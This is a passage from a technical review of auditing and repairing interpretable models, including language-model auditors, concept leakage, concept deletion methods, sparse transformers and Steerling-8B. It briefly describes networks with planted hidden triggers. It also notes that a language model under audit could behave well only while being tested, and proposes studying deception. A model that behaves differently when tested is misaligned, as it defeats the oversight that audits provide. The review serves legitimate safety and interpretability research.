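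An independent study supports the main finding, with different models and a different task. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks to apply four written rules for deciding whether a radiotherapy plan needs a physicist's attention. They planted flaws through the training data. In some networks, for example, one rule applied in training only when another did too, so the network never learned it separately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, given the weights but no tools, named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. In a smaller test, it had no access to the weights and could send each network at most 150 requests. It found all five flaws it was given, each an ignored rule or a shifted threshold, in two to three minutes each instead of up to tens of minutes.

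Simply running the networks on about 400,000 requests and comparing their answers with the written rules identified every flawed network in under half a second. This works only where people can write down the correct answer, as they can for a dosage limit but not for a patient's chance of surviving a stroke.

### Faults that queries could miss

One of the flaws Nusrat and Nusrat planted was a hidden trigger. The network was supposed to refer every request that named a missing structure, but it let such requests through when the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Claude found the trigger in one of three networks by reading the weights and in a different one by querying it. The second find was partly luck, since the range Claude reported was 4.5 times too wide.

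The difficulty follows from simple probability. If a fault affects a share s of the possible inputs, then n random queries all miss it with probability

(1 − s)ⁿ

Suppose a model's inputs are all yes-or-no questions, and a fault appears only when three of them have particular answers. The fault affects one case in eight, and 20 random queries have a 7% chance of missing it. If it requires 20 particular answers, it affects about one case in a million, and a thousand random queries will almost certainly miss it. A calculator can run millions of queries, but the auditor still has to notice a few strange outputs among them. In the stroke audit, the underestimated groups depended on two or three conditions and the steps affected at least 24% of patients, so any sensible set of queries would have covered them.

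The planted flaws were also large. In the pneumonia model that Wang's team edited, the effect of asthma was −0.2, smaller than the one reversal that Astra missed. Liu and Yang also told Astra which three kinds of problem to report. They acknowledge that their study does not show what a language model finds when it isn't told what kind of flaw to look for, which is when an inspector would be most useful.

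An auditor can vary each of twenty-five inputs in turn, but no one can do that with the pixels of a photograph. Earlier language models also had trouble with more complicated systems. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) tested whether they could work out the rules of hidden programs and equations. Choosing their own queries helped less as the programs became more complex, because the language models tended to propose overly elaborate explanations. It helped more on the harder equations, where they tended to overlook things.

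The stroke audit is also a single preprint about one language model and one trial. The trial's data are public and much studied, so Astra may have been trained on its results. That would weaken the evidence that Astra can find unexpected relationships more than the evidence that it can find flaws, since Liu and Yang made the flaws up. If the system under audit is itself a language model, it could also behave well only while being tested. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give this as a reason to study such systems from the inside.

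### What a readable model still offers

These studies weaken the case for readable models on the kind of data where that case has been strongest. A hospital can find a large fault of a familiar form in a model with a few dozen inputs without seeing the model. The vendor only has to provide access to predictions, so the hospital could audit a secret product that Rudin would want banned. On the other hand, choosing the readable stroke models over the opaque ones would not have reduced accuracy on this data.

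Nobody has yet directly compared auditing an EBM by reading its curves with auditing it by queries. Liu and Yang had Astra query EBMs but never showed it the curves, while Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the curves but no way to query. An experiment could have the same language model audit EBMs with small flaws that it isn't told about, giving it the curves in half of the audits and only queries in the other half.

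There is reason to expect the structure of a readable model to help even then, partly because it lets an auditor check the whole model with few queries. If a GAM has 20 features with ten possible values each, an auditor who knows that it is additive can recover all of it with 181 queries: one for a baseline patient, and nine more for each feature, changing only that feature. In the surgery model from the beginning of this account, the log-odds are −0.7 for a 70-year-old with a fast heart rate and −1.9 for an 88-year-old with the same heart rate. The difference of 1.2 is the entire suspicious drop on the age curve, and it will be the same at every other heart rate. Spot checks can't give this assurance about a neural network, however many are done, because its behaviour at one heart rate doesn't guarantee its behaviour at another.

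Decision trees have a similar advantage if the auditor can see the path each input takes through the tree. *XAudit* (2022) proves that such an auditor can find out whether the tree uses a given feature, such as race, with a number of queries roughly proportional to the size of the tree. Without the paths, the best comparable method it cites takes time that can double with each extra level of the tree.

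An additive structure also makes reports easier to check. If a language model reports that an additive model's predicted risk jumps at a blood pressure of 160, a doctor can check this by looking at one curve, because the jump in log-odds is the same for every patient. In a neural network, the jump may exist for some patients and not for others, so a reader also has to ask which patients the report describes.

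The assurance holds only if the model really has this structure, and some models in the stroke audit did not. Liu and Yang added their flaws as a separate layer on top of the finished models. Astra was told that it was auditing a logistic regression or an EBM, but the copies with an underestimated group contained an extra rule that appeared in none of the original weights or curves. An inspector who read only those weights or curves would have approved every such copy. Queries exposed the rule because they test the software that will be used on patients, including any installation mistakes. A hospital with a readable model can make the same check by sending it random combinations of inputs and comparing the answers with the sum of the published curves.

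## Whether deleting a spurious component removes its influence

The fourth premise of the safety argument is that, once a spurious component is found, deleting or correcting it removes its influence on the predictions. Varshney and Alemzadeh had already seen how this could fail, because other features in their loan data could stand in for the applicant's surname. Later experiments on image models confirmed the concern. Deletion alone slightly raised worst-group accuracy in one kind of model and lowered it, sometimes drastically, in another.

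### How a substitute takes over

Suppose a linear model predicts an outcome y from two features of a photograph. Feature b measures how much water is in the background, and feature c measures how blue the picture is. All three variables have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between y and b is 0.8, and c is a noisy copy of b, with a correlation of 0.95. Blueness is related to y only through b, so its correlation with y is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

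With both features in the model, least-squares training gives these weights:

weight of b = (0.8 − 0.95 × 0.76) / (1 − 0.95²) = 0.8

weight of c = (0.76 − 0.95 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.95²) = 0

An inspector deletes b after seeing that the model relies on the background. If the developer then refits the model to the same data, the weight of c rises from 0 to 0.76. The table shows the average squared error of each version, first on data like the training data and then in a place where the background is unrelated to y.

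| Model | Error on similar data | Error where the background means nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.8 × b | 0.36 | 1.64 |
| b deleted, not refitted | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| b deleted and refitted, 0.76 × c | 0.42 | 1.58 |

In the new place, the refitted model is almost as bad as the original, and worse than a model that always predicts the average. This failure doesn't show up on the old data, where refitting recovers nearly all the lost accuracy.

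Skipping the refit avoids the problem here only because c started with a weight of zero. Many training programs add a penalty for large weights, which tends to spread weight across similar features. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, b gets a weight of 0.51 and c gets 0.25. Deleting b then leaves c's weight in place, even without a refit.

A GAM can also keep some of a spurious component's influence after the component is deleted. When the physicians deleted the asthma effect, they left every other curve unchanged, so no other curve could take on the effect, but any curve that already carried part of it would have kept that part. The editing program used by Wang and colleagues ranks the other features by how unusual their values are among the patients an edit affects, so an inspector could start looking for substitutes at the top of that list.

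Refitting can also bring in a good substitute. If c had measured webbed feet, the developer would have wanted its weight to rise. But the training program uses only correlations with y, so it selects whichever feature predicts y best.

### Scores that carry more than their names

In the linear example, an honest inspector could at least see c and delete it too. A concept bottleneck model can hide the substitute inside a component that looks sound. Suppose that half of a set of birds are waterbirds, and that brown wings are equally common in waterbirds and landbirds. A network scores the concept "brown wings" like this:

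| | Brown wings | Other wings |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Landbird | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The network's "brown wings" scores are always correct when rounded to yes or no, but the exact scores also indicate the kind of bird. If the network got that extra information from the background, deleting the concept "water" would not remove it from the "brown wings" scores.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that learned concept representations carry information beyond their named concepts, a problem called concept leakage. They also showed that the natural remedies don't fully work and that the leakage misleads people who interpret the final prediction. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classified people as male partly by encoding the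 name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace part of the leakage to concept lists that are too short for the task. If the named concepts cannot separate the classes, training puts extra information into the concept scores to compensate. Training the final step on these scores instead of the true concepts improves its predictions, but it also makes the concepts less accurate and harder to correct by hand.

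Because leakage tends to help accuracy, ordinary tests will not expose it. One way to detect it is to look at concepts that should be useless for predicting the label. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* ranks concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, then trains two simple classifiers on the few weakest, one using the true values and the other using the model's scores. If the scores predict the label better than the true values do, they contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

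Other researchers measure the extra information directly. The mutual information I(u; v) between two quantities is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and the entropy H(v) is how much uncertainty there was to begin with. Write c for a concept's true value and ĉ for its score. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this formula for concept-task leakage:

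CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

For "brown wings", CTL is 1, the maximum, because the score fully reveals the kind of bird while the true value reveals nothing about it. This is so even though the concept is 100% accurate. A companion measure, inter-concept leakage, measures how much more two scores reveal about each other than the two true concepts do. This matters for deletion because it can show that a remaining score contains information about a deleted concept.

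Low values need careful interpretation, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both measures for four designs, with one training run each. Average CTL was 0.05 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.10 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers. An energy-based design scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image and can bypass its concepts. The values also depend on how they are estimated. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimated a related measure with several kinds of classifier, mostly on artificial data, and found that the choice of classifier affected how stable the results were.

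Even a low leakage score would not make deletion safe. "Beach" and "sea" often appear together in real photographs, so their concept scores would overlap even if both were perfectly clean, and neither measure would count that overlap as leakage.

The most direct remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the final step, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an ad hoc bottleneck. Rounding would remove the hidden information from the "brown wings" score, but it wouldn't fix a network that answers "yes" to webbed feet whenever it sees water. Developers can also limit how many concepts contribute to a prediction, as *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) does, because fewer scores can carry less hidden information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes the view that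 every leak is a defect. Tolerating some leakage may be reasonable when the goal is accuracy with an incomplete list of concepts, but an inspector who wants to delete a component has to know where its influence is.

### Deleting concepts from two kinds of image model

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, tested the effect of deleting concepts on the Waterbirds photographs and on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures in which the animal correlates with an indoor or outdoor setting. They used two kinds of model. PIP-Net is a prototype network that learns between 100 and 200 visual concepts and displays each as a set of image patches. Post-hoc CBM scores named concepts, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak", using a network trained to match images with text, and relies on only 10 to 30 of them.

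Six computer science graduate students reviewed each model's concepts and marked the spurious ones. Their instructions warned them about shortcuts, using the example of a model that recognised wolves by the snow, and the researchers had deliberately included suspicious candidates among the named concepts. The study is therefore better evidence about repairing a fault than about whether people would notice it unprompted.

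Each marked set of concepts then went through several repairs. These are the average worst-group accuracies, in per cent:

| Repair | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Post-hoc CBM, birds | Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Deletion | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

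Deletion gave PIP-Net about two and a half points on each task. For Post-hoc CBM it was harmful on both. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that this model, with so few concepts, had leaned on the backgrounds and neglected the birds, so that little of use remained once the backgrounds had gone. (Deletion can do far better than this, as it did when SHIFT removed gender features from a language model.)

Ordinary retraining means deleting the concepts and then training further on the same biased photographs. Post-hoc CBM then switched to related concepts, almost exactly as in the linear example. It had used "harbor" and "lake" to recognise waterbirds, and after retraining it used "water". For landbirds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree", and in the cat pictures, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase".

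All these substitutes have accurate names, so a second inspection would probably catch them. The students could not mark them in the first inspection, presumably because the original model gave them little or no weight and the students saw only the concepts in use. An inspector could save some trouble by checking the full list of available names beforehand and ruling out every background concept.

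### Weakening the correlation itself

The substitution happens because any feature that correlates with the background helps the model classify the training photographs. CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's three-step method, addresses this cause.

The program runs the model on every training image and records the scores of the concepts that the user marked. A waterbird photographed at sea might score high for "beach" and low for "forest". These scores serve as rough labels for the background, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

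**Reweight.** The program pairs each image's background scores with its correct answer, then makes a second set of pairs by shuffling the answers. In the shuffled set, background and bird have nothing to do with each other. It trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If η is the probability that a given pair came from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight

η / (1 − η)

A waterbird on land looks like a shuffled pair. If η is 0.8 for that image, it counts four times in training.

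A few rare images with large weights can make training unstable, so the program also augments some of the common ones. The lower an image's weight, the more likely the program is to alter it. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that show the marked concepts. For Post-hoc CBM, it blends in a picture of a marked concept at a quarter strength. For example, it might add bamboo to a photo of a waterbird at sea. The label stays "waterbird", so bamboo no longer reliably indicates a landbird.

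Enouen and Galhotra report the average weights that one student's choices produced on Waterbirds. The last column below shows the weight that would make bird and background independent, calculated from the number of images.

| Training images | Number | Average weight | Weight for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
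| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Weighting weakens the link between bird type and background but does not remove it. Before weighting, 5% of the waterbirds and 95% of the landbirds were on land. Afterwards the shares were about 39% and 88%, so a model could still gain from using the background, but much less. The model's own scores are imperfect labels, and the calculation would omit any background that the student failed to mark.

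This result is still encouraging for the safety argument. Sagawa's team had to know the group of every training image, while CBDebug only requires a person to identify a handful of concepts, which is possible because the model's concepts are visible. On the bird images, PIP-Net also did better with CBDebug than with Learning from Failure, an automatic method that estimates the bias from how training proceeds. Learning from Failure reached 75.4% accuracy on the worst group, slightly better than when a person deleted the bad concepts and did nothing more.

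Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy on the birds varied widely across the six sessions, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points after deletion and 16.2 after CBDebug. The reweighting step without augmentation averaged 55.6%, higher than the full method, but the results are too noisy to tell which is better. The sessions started from only three trained copies of each model. Some of the variation may come from the students, since pairs who inspected the same Post-hoc CBM agreed on only 51.4% of their choices for birds and 44.8% for cats and dogs. For PIP-Net on birds, pairs agreed on 97.9% of their choices, and the results varied much less.

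### Letting a language model choose the concepts

Enouen and Galhotra repeated the Post-hoc CBM experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo in place of the students. They gave it each concept's name and asked whether the concept was spurious. GPT-3.5-turbo is far older than the model that audited the stroke predictions, and it deleted more concepts than the students had. Using it allowed the researchers to add two datasets, including CelebA, a collection of faces in which the task is to tell blonde hair from dark and gender is the spurious cue. The first three columns give worst-group accuracy in per cent.

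| Repair | Birds | Cats and dogs | CelebA | CelebA, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 84.5 | 8.7 | 76.2 |
| Deletion | 2.5 | 79.6 | 6.5 | 19.9 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 38.0 | 83.0 | 22.2 | 79.9 |
| Reweighting only | 61.9 | 84.1 | 53.3 | 73.9 |
| CBDebug | 58.3 | 87.5 | 51.3 | 68.7 |

Deletion alone left the CelebA model misclassifying four in five faces. CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by 42.6 points but lowered average accuracy by 7.5 points. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use. If the faces in use resemble the training faces, average accuracy matters more, and a developer who looked only at the average would choose ordinary retraining. Reweighting alone did better than the full method on both CelebA measures, so the blended images seem to have reduced accuracy somewhat on that dataset.

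Before CBDebug's repair, the five most important concepts for dark hair included "male face", "blackness" and "box". Afterwards, they were "dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house". "Dark color" is an improvement, but "house" has no obvious connection to hair. Concepts like this may also reflect accidental correlations in the photographs, or their scores may carry information that their names don't describe.

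The other new dataset contained images of skin lesions, with spurious cues such as rulers and ink marks. On test images chosen to expose reliance on those cues, the original model had an AUC of 0.39, worse than guessing. CBDebug raised it to 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.12, which is still too low for hospital use regardless of which cues the model had stopped relying on.

### Penalising a concept that comes back

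An earlier method changes what training minimises and leaves the images alone. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, called it ProtoPDebug. A person looks at the training images that each prototype matches best and marks the prototype as bad or, optionally, as good. The program cuts out the matching part of the image and puts it on a forbidden list or a list to keep. It then retrains the network to minimise

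usual loss + λ₁ × forgetting loss + λ₂ × remembering loss

The forgetting loss rises when any prototype resembles a forbidden cut-out, and the remembering loss rises when the prototypes stop resembling the good cut-outs. The person then inspects the new prototypes, and the cycle repeats until they see nothing wrong. One cut-out covers every image that contains the same cue, and a person can forbid snow for wolves while allowing it for winter scenes. CBDebug cannot do this because it treats a spurious concept as spurious for every class.

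One test of ProtoPDebug used five bird species, with a coloured square added to the training photographs of three of them. ProtoPDebug matched a network trained on clean photographs after receiving one example of each square. A rival method did not match it even with the relevant pixels marked in every training image. But the repaired network sometimes began using the water in the background, which was not on the list of forbidden features.

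The researchers also saw this with natural backgrounds. The network first relied on tree branches to identify one bird species, and after they forbade the branches, it relied on a chain that also appeared in that species' photographs. They accepted all the prototypes after two rounds of corrections, and the average F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of detections that are right with the share of cases detected) rose from 0.56 to 0.62.

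Their most relevant test for safety used chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. The network was trained on two collections of images and tested on two others, so shortcuts learned from the first pair were unlikely to help. Several rounds of correction raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54. Few studies of interpretable models can report such a large gain on data from new sources, but the detector still makes many mistakes.

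Enouen and Galhotra had less success with ProtoPDebug. On PIP-Net it reached 71.6% on the worst group of birds, against 71.9% with no repair, and it made no difference for cats and dogs. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and their students gave feedback only once, while ProtoPDebug is meant to run for several rounds. Still, a plausible reason for the result is that banning particular patches does not change the photographs, so land and water continue to predict the answer. A background can also take many more forms than a coloured square.

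### Choosing among equally accurate models

Retraining after every correction is slow. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish, Rudin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, Proto-RSet, that avoids it by computing in advance a large set of prototype networks that fit the training data about equally well. When a person rejects a prototype, Proto-RSet switches to a network in the set that doesn't use it.

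The full set would be impossible to compute, so the program keeps the image-processing layers and the prototypes fixed and varies only the final weights w, which say how much each prototype counts. Let w\* be the best weights, ℓ(w\*) their loss, and θ the largest loss that the developer will accept. Then the acceptable weights are approximately those for which

½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*) ≤ θ − ℓ(w\*)

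The matrix H describes how quickly the loss grows in each direction away from w\*. The acceptable weights form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. Deleting a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which restricts the weights to a plane. If that plane doesn't meet the ellipsoid, every acceptable network uses that prototype, and the program reports this.

In the linear example, the best model had an error of 0.36. If the developer accepts errors up to 0.45, the program can delete b, but every remaining model gives c a weight between 0.59 and 0.93. If the limit is 0.40, the program cannot delete b. Because b improved accuracy on the training data, any model guaranteed to stay about as accurate without it has to make up the difference with other components. Donnelly and colleagues report a real case in which deleting one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. They describe the two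 prototypes as fairly different, but a person has to judge whether the second was a better reason for the prediction.

The method has a clear advantage in speed. The researchers put coloured squares on the training photographs of 100 bird species and asked 31 people, recruited online, to delete the prototypes the model had learned from the squares. Participants deleted an average of 81 prototypes each.

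| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion alone | under 0.1 minutes | −6.4 points |
| Deletion, with retraining of the final weights | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 |

ProtoPDebug's results have a standard deviation of 10.4 points, compared with 0.7 for Proto-RSet. The retraining method in the second row only penalises the use of deleted prototypes, and some of them kept a share of the weight. Proto-RSet sets their weights to exactly zero. But a zero weight on a prototype doesn't show that the squares have no influence, because the image-processing layers still respond to them as before and another prototype could pass the information on. Pasting squares onto clean photographs and checking whether the predictions change would settle the question, which measurements of time and accuracy cannot do.

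Donnelly's team also tried Proto-RSet on a model that classifies skin lesions. They judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either focused on areas outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Deleting nine of them raised test accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. According to Proto-RSet, the tenth, which also seemed spurious, could not be removed. When the researchers deleted it anyway, along with the other nine, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

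The researchers count this as a success, because the program had warned them against a change that the data strongly contradicted. The result is more worrying for a hospital, because spurious elements come from the data, and the model depended for much of its accuracy on a cue that did not look medically relevant. The prototype may have captured a real sign that the researchers, who are not dermatologists, failed to recognise. Finding out would require collecting images in which the cue appears without the diagnosis, or the diagnosis without the cue.

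## Whether the strategy extends to large language models

The students who repaired the bird classifiers had at most 200 visual concepts to review, whereas a large language model has billions of weights and deals with almost any subject. The fault people fear may also be a general habit, such as flattering users, that no single input feature explains. Two groups have nevertheless tried to build readable language models. Researchers at OpenAI trained small models with so few internal connections that a person can trace some calculations from start to finish. A start-up trained a much larger model, but people can read only the last step of its calculations.

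### Setting most weights to zero

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, represents each token of text as a list of numbers called channels. Every layer reads some channels and adds to others. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of neurons transform the information at each token separately. In an ordinary model, each neuron has thousands of connections, and its activity rarely has one clear meaning.

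Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with most of the connections between neurons removed. After each training update, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with every weight in use and gradually reduced the number they kept over roughly the first half of training. The sparsest models ended with only about one weight in 1,000 in use. Having few connections favors keeping each idea in one place, because spreading it over many neurons would use more of them.

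The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 small tests, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each test, another program searched for the circuit responsible, meaning the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do the task alone:

1. Give every neuron and channel a switch. Turning a switch off freezes that part at its average value on ordinary code, so it carries no information about the text at hand.
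2. Leave the weights alone and train the switches to minimise the error on the test plus a charge for every part left on.
3. Keep just enough parts to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Then count the connections between them.

These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. In the opposite check, the team froze only the circuit and left the rest of the model running. Performance on the tests collapsed, so the models needed these circuits for the tasks.

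### How one model closes a quotation mark

In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and a string that opens with a double mark must close with a double one. One sparse model does this with 12 parts and 9 connections:

- In the first layer of neurons, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single marks.
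- Later, an attention layer looks back for the token where the mark-detecting neuron was active. It copies the value of the other neuron from there to the end of the text.
- A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

A programmer might have written the same procedure. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. Gao's team is therefore optimistic that someone could have found the circuit by following connections, without starting from the test.

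The team chose three of the tests because they looked simple, and spent about a working day explaining the circuit for each. They only partly explained the circuit that tracks a variable's type. Only some parts of the quotation circuit have the same meaning across all the training code.

### A fault found by reading the circuit

Another test was whether a model could close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. Gao's team found that the model calculates the average number of open brackets per token, not the total, and predicts a double closing bracket if the average is high enough. The table shows the consequences with made-up numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

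| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short plain list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket, wrong |
| Plain list after a comment containing a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, wrong |

The researchers predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them in the model. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

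Averaging is a spurious element in the sense used here, because it works on lists of the usual length and causes errors on others. Nobody planted it, and people found it by reading the model. But it was a small fault in a behaviour the researchers had already chosen to study. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the team left out of its simplified account have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could easily have traced this circuit without starting from the task. Someone searching the whole model for unknown faults would have no such starting point.

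Deleting the average would not repair this fault either, because the model uses it to judge how deeply a list is nested. A later attention layer also performs nearly the same calculation and adds the result to the same channel. Gao's team removed this duplicate to simplify its description, but anyone trying to remove the average would have to find the duplicate too, or some of the signal would remain.

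### What sparse training costs

Removing connections makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao's team could get both smaller circuits and better predictions by widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply dense blocks of numbers, and when the nonzero weights are scattered, these blocks are mostly zeros. Better software could recover some of the loss, but Gao's team does not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones, or anyone to train a frontier model this way. The team also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural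 networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that even in the small models, large parts of the computation remain unexplained.

The explained circuits may also be incomplete. Freezing a part at its average value is a fairly mild test of whether it matters. A stricter test would set the part to any of the values it takes on other text and check that the circuit still works. In early experiments, Gao's team found this stricter test much harder to pass.

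Given these drawbacks, the researchers propose using sparse models mainly for study. In a forum post announcing the work, Gao hopes for a fully readable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model (leogao, 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). Findings from it might apply to ordinary models, as the bracket fault did.

The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges to study a narrow set of important behaviours,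 such as deception. The sparse model would then imitate the opaque model that people use, so Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations would apply.

### Passing predictions through concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a concept bottleneck model built on a transformer. The model has eight billion weights, hundreds of times as many as the largest sparse models that Gao's team could keep readable. The claims about it below are Guide Labs' own.

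For *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the tags into about 33,000 concepts. A concept can be a broad subject such as politics, a narrow one such as ranked-choice ballot counting, or a tone such as sarcasm. They trained another program to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts.

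The labels apply to whole passages, while Steerling scores concepts at each token. Training therefore combines the scores k₁, k₂ and so on into a probability that the concept appears somewhere in the passage:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…

Three tokens with scores of 0.5 each give a combined score of 0.875. Training pushes the combined score up if the passage has the label and down if it doesn't. The labels don't determine which token should have the high score.

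Each concept also has a direction, a list of numbers that Steerling adds in proportion to the concept's score. Just before predicting a token, the transformer has a list of numbers h, which the program splits into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the sum for the named concepts, û is the sum for about 100,000 further concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. The final step is linear, so each part contributes separately to the score of every possible next token.

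This equation is exact for any network and any list of concepts, because ε is defined as the difference. Training makes it informative. The training program randomly switches off ε so that the model does not rely on it, trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones leave out, and penalises overlap between the two groups. It also often replaces predicted concept scores with the true labels to limit concept leakage.

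Deleting a concept changes the prediction only if the editor holds the remainder, ε, fixed. If the program recalculated ε after someone set the concept's score to zero, ε would grow by exactly the deleted amount and the prediction would stay the same.

Steerling's own method of suppressing a concept goes further by pushing the transformer's activations away from the concept's direction in several layers, then lowering the scores of tokens that the concept makes more likely. Simply subtracting the concept would also raise the scores of tokens it makes less likely, which for a concept about publishing include unrelated words such as "breakpoints".

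The transformer that computes h is as opaque as any other, and the readable module holds only 4% of the weights. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model. Suppose Steerling advised sending home pneumonia patients who have asthma. The concepts behind its words might be "respiratory disease" and "outpatient care". A reader could not tell from these concepts that the model had learned the advice from the survival of patients in intensive care.

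### How much the concepts explain

In February 2026, Guide Labs reported that concepts accounted for over 84% of the contribution to each token. The later technical report gives 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the remainder. Both figures include unnamed concepts as well as named ones. People can describe an unnamed concept by examining the text that activates it, as they do with a sparse autoencoder's features, but that explanation is post hoc. Neither figure therefore measures how much of a prediction depends on concepts that were named from the start.

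The calculation can also understate the importance of the remainder. For a token y, it is

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

where each term is that part's contribution to the score of y. Suppose the named concepts contribute +10, the unnamed ones −9 and the remainder +2. The total is 3, and the formula gives the concepts a share of 19/21, or 90%. Yet without the remainder, the score would fall from 3 to 1.

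Guide Labs reported that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But smaller versions that Madsen's team trained without a remainder performed so much worse that the team kept it. Benchmark averages also do not establish that the remainder is harmless, because it could matter a great deal for a few unusual inputs and barely change the average, just as the 56 waterbirds on land barely affected average accuracy.

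### The claim that readability improves with scale

Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes, using amounts of computing that varied a thousandfold. They measured how well each model detects labelled concepts, how much the named and unnamed concepts overlap, what share of a prediction passes through concepts, and whether each concept promotes words that match its name. A language model scored the last measure from 1 to 5. All four measures improved with more computing, and the team concluded that larger models become easier to understand.

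They then used the smaller models to predict Steerling's results in two ways, from the total amount of computing and from the model's size and training data separately. Concept detection came out almost exactly as predicted. These are the other three measures:

| Measure | Better if | Predicted from computing | Predicted from size and data | Steerling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share through concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
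| Match between concepts and words | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

Steerling's overlap was lower than predicted from total compute, a result the report emphasises. But it was about two and a half times the value predicted by the other method, which fitted the smaller models more closely.

Readability did not improve steadily during Steerling's own training either. The overlap rose sharply in the last third of the main run, and a late version did not respond reliably when the team amplified or suppressed concepts. The researchers traced the unreliable response to the absence of such interventions during training. They blamed the overlap on a schedule that hid too much of the training text, combined with the model's growing reliance on its own concept scores. They had not seen the overlap rise in smaller trials, so a developer who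 relied on small models to predict readability would have missed it.

The evidence on how much the concept module reduces performance is more encouraging. The team trained matched pairs of models with and without the module. Guide Labs' summary, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes a small performance gap that stays constant as models grow, but the measured gap shrank. In models that predict one token at a time, the loss fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. Madsen's team attributes at least some of this difference to the smallest models, where the module took up as much as 89% of the weights and left little room for anything else.

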